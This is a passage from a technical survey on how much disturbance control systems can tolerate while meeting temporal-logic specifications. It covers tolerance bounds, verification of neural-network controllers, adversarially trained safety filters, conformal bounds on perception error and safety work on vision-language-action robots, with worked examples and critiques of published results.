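With more computing power, the engineer can use a finer grid in dynamic programming or smaller cells in finite abstraction, which makes both methods less conservative. It helps less with constraint tightening or a badly chosen barrier function, because running the same calculation faster gives the same answer. To accept more tasks in those cases, the engineer has to change the formulation, for example by adding feedback to the plan or finding a better barrier function.

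The three-state car-following problem suits dynamic programming because its grid is small and any unnecessary distance between cars reduces the road's capacity. A delivery robot that must keep returning to its charger needs a method for tasks that never end, but an abstraction of its full dynamics may be too large. Engineers often split such a task into two layers. A strategy computed from a finite game selects the next room, and a continuous controller drives the robot there. The proof for the whole robot depends on the continuous controller completing every move in the game under the same disturbances and within any time limit the game includes.

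## How large a disturbance can a controller tolerate?

The methods described so far take the disturbance set D as an input. The designer of a new underwater vehicle may not know how strong the currents will be, so a proof for currents up to 0.2 metres per second may be of little use. Engineers can instead look for the largest D for which the controller still meets its specification.

Suppose D contains every disturbance of size at most ε. The disturbance tolerance of a controller is

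ε* = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every trajectory with |d(t)| ≤ ε at all times satisfies φ }

The supremum (sup) is the largest such ε, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. If the system breaks φ even without disturbances, ε* is zero by the usual convention. Names for this quantity include resilience, disturbance robustness and robustness margin.

Take the system x' = −x + d with |d| ≤ ε, which starts at 0 and must keep x at or below 1 until time T. The worst disturbance is d = ε throughout, which gives x(t) = ε(1 − e^(−t)). This is highest at time T, so the largest tolerable ε is 1/(1 − e^(−T)).

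| Time limit T | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance tolerance | 2.54 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1 |

The tolerance falls as T grows because the disturbance has more time to act. Adding another requirement with "and" can lower the tolerance or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A later deadline for an "eventually" requirement makes the task easier, so it can only raise the tolerance or leave it unchanged.

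A disturbance that stays within 1 also stays within 2, so a controller that passes at ε = 2 passes at every smaller value. For a fixed controller, an engineer can therefore find the tolerance by bisection, which halves the range with each test. With T = 1 and a starting range of 0 to 4, the controller fails at 2, passes at 1 and 1.5, fails at 1.75 and 1.625, and passes at 1.5625. These six tests narrow the tolerance to between 1.5625 and 1.625. If the verification program sometimes returns "undecided", the engineer gets a wider range, from the largest ε with a proof to the smallest ε with a counterexample.

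### Margin and tolerance

A large satisfaction margin does not imply a large disturbance tolerance. Consider three systems that start at 0 and must keep x between −1 and 1 forever:

| System | Margin without disturbances | Disturbance tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| x' = −10x + d | 1 | 10 |
| x' = −x + d | 1 | 1 |
| x' = d | 1 | 0 |

Without disturbances, all three systems stay at 0, so their trajectories and margins are identical. But nothing pulls the last system back towards 0, so a constant disturbance of 0.01 takes it past the limit after 100 seconds. The margin measures how far one trajectory is from violating the specification, while the tolerance also depends on how far disturbances can move the system. The worst-case margin accounts for this movement, but only for a given D. It falls as ε increases, and the tolerance is the value of ε at which it reaches zero.

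*Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction* (Akella and Ames, 2021) gives an example in which a point starts at (0, 0), can move at up to 0.5 per second in each direction, and has 2 seconds to get within 0.1 of a target centred at (0.75, 0.75). The paper's controller brings the point within 0.01 of the centre, a margin of 0.09 out of a possible 0.1, yet a disturbance makes it miss the target. No controller could reach the target against a steady opposing disturbance of 0.2 per second in each direction, because the point could get only as far as (0.6, 0.6) in 2 seconds, which is 0.21 from the centre.

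The same difference explains why, of the two underwater routes described earlier, the one with more space and time to spare withstands less current. In the model used by Verhagen and colleagues, the vehicle has an exposed area of 0.1 at the front and 1.0 at the side. A current of 1 metre per second therefore pushes it at 0.1 metres per second when it points into the current, but at 1 metre per second when it is broadside. The more tolerant route keeps the vehicle pointed into the current near the rock. For that task, with current in one direction only, the vehicle tolerates ±1 metre per second.

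The margin does give a lower bound on the tolerance if the engineer also knows how fast trajectories can separate. Let L be a constant such that the rates of change at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. Akella and Ames show that a disturbance of size ε can then move the system at most ε t e^(Lt) from its undisturbed trajectory by time t. If the undisturbed margin is ρ, the task ends at time b, and each unit of displacement reduces the margin by at most one unit, the tolerance is at least

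ρ / (b e^(Lb))

The exponential makes this bound small for long tasks. The bound allows for trajectories separating as fast as L permits, even when the controller is pulling them together.

### The Segway study

Akella and Ames applied this bound to a simulated Segway with a standard linear controller. The Segway had to stay close to vertical for 2 seconds, and at some moment in that time its position, speed, lean and lean rate all had to be close to zero. The second requirement had a margin of 0.2. With L = 1, the bound is 0.2/(2e²), or about 0.01.

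For the "always" part, they used a barrier function. At each permitted state, they calculated the largest disturbance that would still satisfy the barrier inequality, then took the smallest of these values. This calculation has no exponential in time and gave a tolerance of 0.89. The guarantee for the combined specification holds only up to the smaller tolerance, 0.01. Since the two tolerances come from different methods, the gap doesn't show that the part with the 0.01 tolerance is 89 times more sensitive to disturbances.

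They then ran 1,000 simulations of the "always" part with random disturbances of up to 0.89, and 1,000 of the whole task with disturbances of up to 0.01. Every run succeeded. Like the random searches in falsification, these simulations are weak evidence about the worst case.

The figure of 0.01 also depends on the assumption that L is at most 1, which is hard to reconcile with the model. If two states differ only in speed, their positions change at rates that differ by the same amount. This makes L at least 1, and any effect of speed on acceleration makes it larger. With L = 2, the guaranteed tolerance would drop from 0.01 to about 0.002.

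### Choosing the controller and the disturbance set together

For a fixed controller, a low tolerance may only mean that the controller is poor. Verhagen and colleagues therefore search for the controller and the disturbance set together:

maximise the size of D over all controllers K and sets D such that K achieves robust satisfaction of φ under D

Their algorithm starts with a large D and works backwards from the end of the task. For each leg, it computes the backward reachable set, which here contains the states from which a controller can complete the leg however the current varies within D. If this set doesn't include the whole previous zone, the algorithm shrinks D slightly and tries again. A sequence of legs can tolerate only as much disturbance as its least tolerant leg. For an "or", the algorithm keeps the option with the highest tolerance.

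Verhagen and colleagues explain that bisection, though it would need fewer steps, doesn't work when the task contains "eventually" or "until". Each leg then has several possible start and end times, each with a different tolerance. The vehicle has to leave a zone at the moment one leg ends and the next begins, so the algorithm needs the whole list of times and tolerances to find the best combination. Searching for only the best value on one leg would discard times that the other legs need.

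In the larger of the two examples, an underwater vehicle has 12 seconds to inspect one of two pairs of zones and reach its final position. It can tolerate currents within ±0.3 metres per second in each direction if it inspects one pair, but only ±0.15 if it inspects the other. The algorithm found the ±0.3 bound in 93 seconds, starting from ±0.65 and using steps of 0.05.

The hardest part of the better option is staying inside a zone from 8 to 8.5 seconds, because the vehicle can't directly counteract a current from the side. The tolerance is either 0.05 or 0.3, depending on when the vehicle leaves the previous zone. For the final leg alone, it would be 0.5.

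The true tolerance may be higher than 0.3, because the algorithm requires a controller to succeed from every point in a zone, even if the vehicle would only arrive in one corner of it. Verhagen and colleagues accept this possible underestimate because finding the true maximum is intractable. They also assume that the time windows of the different parts of the task don't overlap.

### Bounding the whole trajectory

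Das and colleagues use a matrix A_J(t) to bound how far disturbances can move a linear system from its undisturbed path by time t, without computing sets of states. For x' = −x + d, this matrix is the factor 1 − e^(−t) from above. They derive A_J(t) from the system's Jordan form, which separates its motion into parts that each grow or decay at their own rate.

An older method takes the absolute value of every coefficient, which discards the minus signs that make a system stable. For x' = −x + d with |d| ≤ ε, it bounds the deviation from the undisturbed trajectory by ε(e^t − 1). After 20 seconds this bound is about 485 million times ε, while the largest possible deviation is just under ε.

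To find the tolerance, Das and colleagues shift the undisturbed trajectory by A_J(t)ω, where ω can take any value between −ε and ε. They look for the largest ε at which every shifted trajectory has a positive margin. A computer can test only finitely many values of ω, so they use scenario optimisation, which replaces the infinitely many constraints with a finite sample. They also calculate how much the margin can change between neighbouring samples. If every sampled margin exceeds that amount, the margins in between are also positive, so the guarantee is deterministic rather than probabilistic.

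They report five tolerances from four case studies:

| System | Requirement | Reported tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | Current and speed stay in a safe range for 20 s | 0.2089 |
| Electric motor | Current and speed reach a target range between 15 and 20 s | 0.0187 |
| Building with five rooms | 16–24 °C for 6 hours, and 18–22 °C from hour 3 to hour 4 | ±0.4017 °C |
| Nonlinear oscillator | Enter a small region within 7 s and stay for 5 s, while avoiding another region | 0.0396 |
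| Car and fire engine at a crossing | At least 3 m apart for 10 s | 2.0871 m/s |

The older method gives only 2.3 × 10^(−10) and 6.6 × 10^(−5) for the two motor requirements. For the crossing, Das and colleagues also simulated a disturbance of 3 m/s, which caused a collision, so the true tolerance must be below 3 m/s.

These values shouldn't be treated as proven, partly because the shifted trajectories don't represent every disturbance. For x' = −x + d starting from 0, each shifted trajectory stays on one side of zero, so it satisfies "x ≤ 0.1 after 1 second, or x ≥ −0.1 after 2 seconds" however large ε is. But a disturbance of +1 for the first second and −1 for the next takes x to 0.63 and then to −0.40, which violates the requirement.

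Three of the reported values also conflict with the equations in the paper. In the motor model, a constant disturbance of −0.2 brings the current to about −0.1, but the safe range starts at zero. From 15 to 20 seconds, a constant disturbance of −0.01 keeps the current below zero, which is outside the target range. For the oscillator, a disturbance of 0.0396 that changes sign in time with the natural swing moves the state about 0.10 to either side of zero, but the state must stay within 0.05.

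Das and colleagues show 1,000 successful simulated trajectories for each of these systems. For the oscillator, random disturbances would rarely line up with the swing for long enough to reveal the problem. For the motor, even random disturbances should have taken the current below zero in almost every run, so the simulation probably used different limits from the published ones.

### Margins from a finite game

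An engineer who builds a controller from a finite abstraction can use the same calculation to learn about the disturbances it tolerates. In the earlier example of the balancing robot, gravity doubles the lean at each step and the motors can correct 2 degrees. Without gusts, the robot can stay up from any lean of up to 2 degrees. At a lean of 1.5 degrees, full correction brings it to 1 degree, so a gust of up to 1 degree leaves it in this safe range. The largest gust it can tolerate falls to 0.2 degrees at a lean of 1.9 degrees, and to zero at 2 degrees.

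In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) calculate such an allowance for every cell and command. For a safety requirement, they measure how far the set of possible next states can expand in every direction before it leaves the safe set. Their earlier method let the set expand only until it touched a cell that wasn't already among the possible next cells. This kept every move in the game the same, which is more than safety requires, and made the allowance shrink as the cells became smaller.

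They compared the two methods on a vehicle that moves along a line, with position limited to the range 0 to 6 and speed to the range −6 to 6. The table shows the largest allowance found anywhere in the state space when the controller could choose from three commands.

| Number of cells | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 0.118 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| New method | 0.899 | 0.975 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

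With five or ten commands, the new method's values were the same, and the old method's were between 0.031 and 0.129. Across all the tests, the largest disturbance the new method allowed was about 7 to 54 times the old method's.

These maxima make the controller look more tolerant than it is, because the allowance falls to zero elsewhere in the state space. The guarantee holds only if the disturbance at each step stays below the allowance for the current state and command. The balancing robot can survive a 1-degree gust at a lean of 1.5 degrees, but the gust may leave it at 2 degrees, where it can't survive any gust. If gusts of the same strength can come at every step, the robot starting at 1.5 degrees can tolerate gusts of only 0.5 degrees.

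A second example shows how uneven the allowances can be. A wheeled robot had to avoid two obstacles, settle in one region and then another, and then return repeatedly to a third. For the last part, the allowances ranged from 0 to 0.7, with an average of 0.079. In simulation, the robot succeeded with disturbances at the calculated limit but hit an obstacle with larger ones.

When the specification is to reach a target, the synthesis algorithm builds layers of cells around the target, and the controller guarantees that each step moves the system at least one layer closer. Ait Si and colleagues measure how far the set of next states can expand before it leaves the next layer. They prove that the layers are preserved up to this limit and that any larger disturbance changes the synthesis calculation. The specification may still hold beyond the limit. For example, a gust that delays the robot by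 one step exceeds the limit, but the robot may still reach the target one step later.

### Control effort and energy

A higher tolerance usually requires stronger motors. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* defines the effort of a task as the smallest command limit under which some controller can satisfy φ for a given disturbance bound. To keep the balancing robot within a lean of 1.5 degrees against gusts of 0.5 degrees, the motors must be able to correct 2 degrees per step. Each extra 0.1 degrees of gust adds 0.1 degrees to the required correction. The paper also combines tolerance and effort in one objective, w₁ × tolerance − w₂ × effort, where the designer chooses the weights.

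*Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Das, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) measures how much extra energy, defined as the sum of the squared commands, a controller needs under a disturbance of a given size. The paper calls this extra energy "energetic resilience", so a higher value is worse, unlike in the other uses of "resilience". In a fighter-jet model with disturbances of up to 0.1, staying in a safe region for six steps took an extra 1.787, while reaching the same region at step five took only 0.048 extra. Staying in the region takes more because the controller has to correct deviations at every step, whereas it can let the aircraft stray before step five if it only has to reach the region then.

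### Exact values, lower bounds and probabilities

As with the worst-case margin, a simulation that violates the specification gives an upper bound on the tolerance, and a proof gives the lower bound needed for a guarantee.

| Work | Controller | What the method gives |
|---|---|---|
| Verhagen and colleagues | Chosen together with D | Lower bound, apart from errors due to the grid |
| Akella and Ames | Fixed | Lower bound, if the constant L is correct |
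| Das and colleagues | Fixed | Intended as a lower bound, but the test can miss disturbances |
| Ait Si and colleagues | Fixed, from a finite game | A sufficient limit for each state and command |
| *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis* | Chosen to maximise tolerance | Exact for some linear problems, probabilistic for nonlinear ones |

The exact results in the last row apply to linear systems whose state must lie in a given flat-sided region at each step. If the controller is a fixed schedule of commands, finding the highest tolerance is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. With linear feedback, the constraints contain products of the unknowns, so a solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best. That solution still gives a lower bound on the highest tolerance, because its controller satisfies every constraint. The results are exact only for linear controllers,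 and a nonlinear one might tolerate more.

For nonlinear systems, the designer draws random disturbance signals and looks for the controller with the highest tolerance among those that work for all of them. The theory then gives an upper bound on the probability that a new random signal will make the controller fail. For example, the result might be that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of signals cause a failure. More samples can make both figures stricter, but they can't guarantee robust satisfaction.

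### What a single number leaves out

The tolerance depends on the system's starting state. In the earlier car-following example, where both cars travel at 30 m/s, a follower with a gap of 60 metres avoids a collision as long as the lead car brakes at no more than 8.2 m/s². With a gap of 80 metres, the limit is 13 m/s². If the gap is more than 114.6 metres, the follower can stop in time even if the lead car stops instantly. The tolerance for a set of starting states is the lowest tolerance of any state in the set, so including one very short gap can reduce it to almost nothing.

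When d has several components, the tolerance also depends on how the designer measures the size of d. Under the infinity norm, which takes the largest component, a limit of 1 allows every component to reach 1 at once. Under the Euclidean norm, two components of 1 give d a size of 1.41, which exceeds that limit. The Segway has four state variables, so a Euclidean limit of 0.01 allows only 0.005 in each if all four are disturbed equally. The four variables also have different units, so measuring angle in degrees instead of radians would change the tolerance for the same Segway.

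A single ε also fixes the shape of D. The box used by Verhagen and colleagues has the same limit in both directions, so the weaker direction can determine the result for both. A vehicle that can withstand a current of 1 metre per second from the north but only 0.3 from the east gets a tolerance of 0.3. If the strong currents at a site all come from the north, a designer relying on this figure could wrongly conclude that the vehicle can't operate there. The designer can stretch the box to match the expected currents and look for the largest multiple of that shape, but this requires some of the prior knowledge that the reversed question was meant to avoid.

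Where the disturbance enters the equations also matters. The building model multiplies the outdoor temperature by 0.01, so a 0.4 °C change outside changes a room's temperature by only about 0.02 °C in six hours. If the reported limit of 0.4017 applied directly to the rate at which the rooms warm or cool, it would correspond to a change of about 40 °C outside.

Finally, ε limits the strength of a disturbance but not its duration. Suppose the system x' = −x + d starts at 0. A bound on strength alone guarantees that x stays at or below 1 only if the bound is at most 1, since a stronger disturbance might last long enough to push x past 1. But a disturbance of 5 that lasts 0.2 seconds raises x only to 0.91. A designer who knows that strong disturbances are short can therefore prove more by bounding both strength and duration.

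## What can be guaranteed when the controller or its perception is learned?

The proofs so far assume controllers that engineers can write down as a formula or a table, and sensors with a known error. Many newer machines use neural networks trained on data. The available guarantee depends on what the network does. If it is the controller, engineers can sometimes prove robust satisfaction in the usual sense. If it approximates a value function, the theorems hold for the exact function, and the approximation needs separate evidence. If it estimates the state from camera images, the proof needs a limit on the network's error, and that limit has to come from data.

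### A neural network as the controller

A trained network is a fixed function, so it can replace K in the definition of robust satisfaction. To check whether the network meets the specification, a program has to compute a set that contains every command the network could give from a whole set of states. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a simple function to z, often the ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

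Weighted sums are easy to bound, and so is a ReLU whose input z has the same sign over the whole set. A ReLU is harder to bound when z can have either sign, so the program encloses it between two straight lines. If z ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which joins the end points (−1, 0) and (3, 3), and the lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The program carries such lines from layer to layer until it has two linear functions of the state that bound the network's command from above and below.

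These brackets can be loose. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.75, while the ReLU gives 0. The program can remove this error by treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, because the ReLU is a straight line in each. But 20 such neurons can produce about a million combinations, so programs do this only for the neurons that seem to matter most.

The program follows the whole system one control period at a time. It computes a set containing every command the network could issue for the current set of states, uses forward reachability to find where those commands can take the system in one period, and repeats both steps from the new set of states.

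Errors from one round enter the next and can grow quickly. In the lane example, suppose a network now steers the car, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k), and its output u is always within 0.01 metres of −0.5x. If the program passes on only the range of u, it loses the link between the car's position and the correction. It then has to allow for a car at the right-hand edge steering further right, so a set of radius r grows to radius 1.5r + 0.11. Starting from the centre, the radius grows to 0.11, 0.275 and then 0.52 metres, exceeding the limit of 0.3. If the program keeps u as a function of x, the next radius is 0.5r + 0.11. The radius then never exceeds 0.22, so the car is provably safe.

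*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) preserves this link by joining the network and the physics from every time step into one graph and carrying linear bounds through it. When the bounds are too loose, its program, CLIPPER, splits either a neuron or a set of states, including states in the middle of the run. In two tests with a fixed number of pieces, allowing these intermediate splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

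Akinwande and colleagues tested six programs on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from a 2025 competition. CLIPPER handled ten, proving six requirements and computing reachable sets for four systems whose requirements don't hold. The next best program, CORA, handled eight. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on adaptive cruise control, while CORA took 60. But CLIPPER stores reachable sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit badly when the set rotates. It took 79 seconds on a model of a turning car, while CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13. None of the six programs produced a result for a quadrotor or a docking spacecraft.

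### Results from the 2026 competition

The competition's neural-network category uses continuous-time models for most problems, so its results can differ from those above. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four programs attempted 12 benchmarks. The physical systems have at most 12 state variables. The networks have at most five hidden layers and no more than a thousand neurons. These four benchmarks show the range of outcomes:

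| System | States | Hidden layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | All four programs proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Wheeled vehicle reaches a target within 10 s | 4 | 1 of 500 | Three programs proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set altitude within 5 s | 12 | 3 of 64 | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
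| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 s while docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | No program proved it |

CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces. A third program, JuliaReach, succeeded only when each starting range was 100 times narrower.

The spacecraft has only a third as many state variables as the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying it to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with distance from the target. The spacecraft can also start close to that limit, moving at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a small enclosure error is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove the requirement when the starting speeds were halved.

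Frequent control updates also make verification harder. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the network issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must account for 500 network evaluations. CORA completed this proof only with the starting range shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

Training can make a network easier to verify. In a navigation task, one controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and another of the same size was trained on sets of states rather than single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach and the fourth program, immrax, could verify only the second.

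These proofs cover real closed loops, but most of them allow for little disturbance. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car follows one fixed braking command, and only the starting positions and speeds are uncertain. The wheeled vehicle's acceleration has an error of up to 0.0001, but JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover errors that change during the run.

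In a benchmark based on ACAS X, which replaces the table with nine small networks, the pilot may respond to each piece of advice with any of several accelerations. The programs fixed a rule for choosing one, and the result can depend on that rule. With an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft avoids a near collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Even the second rule is only one strategy for the opponent and may not be the worst, since a different response could lead the networks to give different advice.

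### Training a controller against an opponent

Dynamic programming on a grid is infeasible for a robot with dozens of state variables. Adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the grid with neural networks that learn from simulated play between the controller and the disturbance. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses this approach to build a safety filter.

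They train three networks together. The first, the critic, estimates

Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

where g is the current margin and V the value function. Q is the margin the controller can still secure after command u and disturbance d. The second network chooses u from the state. The third sees both the state and u, and chooses d.

After each simulated step, the training algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the value that the dynamic-programming recursion computes from the next state. It adjusts the controller network to raise Q and the disturbance network to lower it. The disturbance network learns faster, so that it stays close to the worst-case disturbance as the controller changes. The algorithm needs only a simulator, not the equations of motion.

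The finished filter selects the command closest to the robot's proposed command, among those that keep the worst-case Q above a set fraction of V, such as 90%. Searching for the worst disturbance at every step would take too long, so Oh and colleagues train another disturbance network against many versions of the controller and use its output instead.

They prove that with the exact V and Q, the filter always has a permitted command and keeps the system in the robust safe set forever. The proof doesn't cover the trained networks, where a small error can break the guarantee. The balancing robot described earlier is safe up to a lean of 1.5 degrees. If a network puts the boundary at 1.6 degrees, an error of only 0.1, the worst gusts take the robot from there to 1.7, 1.9, 2.3 and then 3.1 degrees, which is a failure.

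A second result is that if the disturbance network's output is a local worst case, the filter's condition also holds for slightly altered versions of that network. A very different disturbance could still be worse. For example, a push from the left might be more dangerous than any similar push, but less dangerous than a push from the right that knocks the robot over.

The evidence about the trained networks comes from experiments. The first uses an inverted pendulum with two state variables, few enough to solve the problem on a grid for comparison. The learned safe set nearly matches the grid solution and is much larger than the set from a hand-designed barrier function. Oh and colleagues started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's set and computed the worst disturbance for that filter. Every run stayed safe, including those with the older filters, so the learned filter's advantage here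 is that it lets the pendulum move in a larger region.

The second experiment simulates a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. A force of up to 50 newtons can push its body at any point and in any direction, and the robot fails if a corner of its body drops within 10 centimetres of the ground. Each method faced the same learned opponent in 50 trials:

| Method | Trials without a failure |
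|---|---|
| No filter | 16% |
| Filter that switches to a learned fallback at the last moment | 38% |
| New filter | 100% |

Oh and colleagues explain that switching at the last moment makes errors in the learned value more damaging. The new filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and the robot keeps walking forward.

Fifty successes are good evidence that the new filter works better than the other two, but they don't establish robust satisfaction. They are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% even against this opponent and from these starting conditions. A stronger opponent than the learned one may also exist.

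More sampling could provide a probabilistic certificate. If 688 random starting states from the learned safe set all led to success, the engineer could be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of starts fail, because a higher failure rate would produce that result less than 0.1% of the time. The guarantee would apply only to the opponent in the simulations, however many starts the engineer tried. Oh and colleagues mention statistical certification as a way to strengthen their filter, but report no certificate for either system.

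### Learning a value function from a grid

A network can also learn from a value function already computed on a grid. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) do this in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* to quickly find the states from which a vehicle can complete an STL task. In their first test, a vehicle with two position and two velocity variables must spend five seconds in one of two zones, reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

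The trained network returned the set of feasible starting states in 0.038 seconds, compared with 39.488 seconds for the grid calculation. This thousandfold speedup excludes the time needed to compute the training data and train the network. Because the training data come from the grid calculation, the method doesn't extend to systems too large for a grid.

The training penalises wrongly accepting a state more heavily than wrongly rejecting one. The learned set was slightly smaller than the grid's. In a test with 100 random starting states, the vehicle completed its task from every state inside the set, and the planner found no valid route from any state outside it.

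The test shows close agreement with the planner. However, Choi and colleagues assume the disturbance is zero, so neither their experiment nor the exact value function behind it provides evidence about robust satisfaction. They expect the method could include disturbances without major changes, though it might then reject feasible tasks.

### Perception error as a disturbance

A controller that relies on a camera acts on an estimate of the state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the estimate as x + e, where the error e always stays in a set E. For a fixed controller π, the closed-loop system is

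x' = f(x, π(x + e), d)

and the opponent chooses both e and d. The usual Hamilton-Jacobi equation for building a controller doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that the controller sees the true state. With a fixed controller, the only remaining choices belong to the opponent, so the standard methods work again. If π is a neural network, the program can enclose every command it might give for estimates in x + E and let the opponent pick any of them. This can only make the result more cautious.

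In the lane example, suppose the controller removes half of the estimated error and the camera is wrong by up to ε metres. The car's greatest distance from the centre is then 0.2 + ε metres, so the car meets its limit of 0.3 metres as long as the camera's error never exceeds 0.1 metres.

That last condition is hard to justify. Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake, but no physical law limits the error of a network that processes images. Low sun or a line of fresh tar might make it place the centre of the lane a metre from its true position. Sasaki and colleagues recall an early study in which barely perceptible changes to an image made a successfully trained network misclassify it.

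Lin and colleagues reply that the bound can always be large enough to contain every error that occurs in deployment, though a larger bound makes the result more conservative. This is true, but an engineer doesn't know those errors in advance. A bound of 1 metre in the lane example would also be useless, because the proof would then allow the car to drift 1.2 metres. Two better replies both use data.

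The first approach is to claim a bound only for tested conditions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes doing this with a perception contract, which specifies a set of estimates that the network may return for each state. The contract applies only in part of the environment, such as a stretch of road in daylight. Engineers prove that the system is safe for every estimate in the set, then use recorded images to check that the network's estimates fall inside it. Researchers have built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing.

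The safety proof is as strong as any other in this field, but the check on the network remains empirical. Still, the restriction makes the claim much easier to test, and the operator can use it to tell when the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Conformal prediction

The second approach replaces the certain bound with one that holds with a stated probability. Conformal prediction gives such a bound without assuming any particular shape for the error's distribution. The engineer records a set of runs, notes the largest perception error in each and sorts these errors. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%.

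*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines this bound with reachability analysis. It computes the reachable sets as if the bound always held. A run can leave those sets only if its perception error exceeds the bound, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. The sets therefore contain the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

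A single bound for all states is often too loose. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) explains that a camera's position estimates are much worse near the edge of its view than in the middle, so one bound makes a robot unnecessarily cautious most of the time. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions, each with its own bound, and divide the permitted 5% among the regions so that the guarantee still covers the whole run.

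They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and a second, with two layers of 16 neurons, controls the thrust. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each with blurred images, and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The table compares the total width of the reachable sets over a run, with the 5% divided equally among the regions. The last row gives the narrowest result from an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state.

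| Bounds | Total width | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Varying with time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets are about a fifth narrower than with the earlier method, but the calculation takes five times as long, which is slow for a system with two state variables. It takes longer because a reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches, and the program has to follow each one separately.

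The test runs support the claimed 95%, but in a vehicle that figure would allow one run in twenty to break the bound. The proof no longer applies to those runs, though they won't necessarily end in accidents. A stricter target needs more data, because N runs can't support a finite bound with a failure probability below 1/(N + 1), which is about 0.07% for 1,500 runs. Reaching one in a billion would take about a billion runs, so conformal prediction doesn't remove the difficulty of testing for very rare events.

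The guarantee also depends on new runs coming from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The position network was trained on images without blur, but the bounds held on blurred images because the runs used to set the bounds had the same blur. Fog that never appeared in those runs could push the errors beyond the bounds. A new controller would require new data.

### Vision-language-action models

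Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) traces a turning point to RT-2, a model that generates actions the way a language model generates words. By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that a complete model of this kind robustly satisfies a specification. These models often have billions of parameters, while the competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons. A proof would also have to account for perception error, because the models take images as input.

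Researchers have mostly worked on training methods and on added safeguards. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls verifiable safety assurance a critical prerequisite for deployment and describes SafeVLA, a system trained to keep a total score for hazardous behaviour below a threshold. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty to trade against other goals, and instead adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints on an existing model's actions. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a small trained network to screen each planned group of actions before the robot carries it out.

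Proving properties of an explicit constraint layer is more promising than proving them of the model behind it, because engineers can write down the layer's rules. The proof would still need a bound on the error in the robot's estimates of obstacle positions. A trained screening network can also make mistakes, so it would need the same kind of evidence as any other learned component. A layer that only blocks dangerous actions can at best guarantee "always" requirements, such as never hitting a person. Whether the robot eventually completes its task would still depend on the unverified model.

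## Where do the disturbance bounds come from, and what happens outside them?

Every proof of robust satisfaction starts from a disturbance set that somebody chose. Designers take their bounds from physics, measurements, industry standards and law.

### Physical limits

Physics gives the firmest bounds. A braking car relies on tyre grip, so on a level road its deceleration can't exceed about μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². On dry asphalt, μ for ordinary tyres is at most about 1. A limit of 10 m/s² therefore covers nearly every braking car, but a car that hits a lorry can exceed it.

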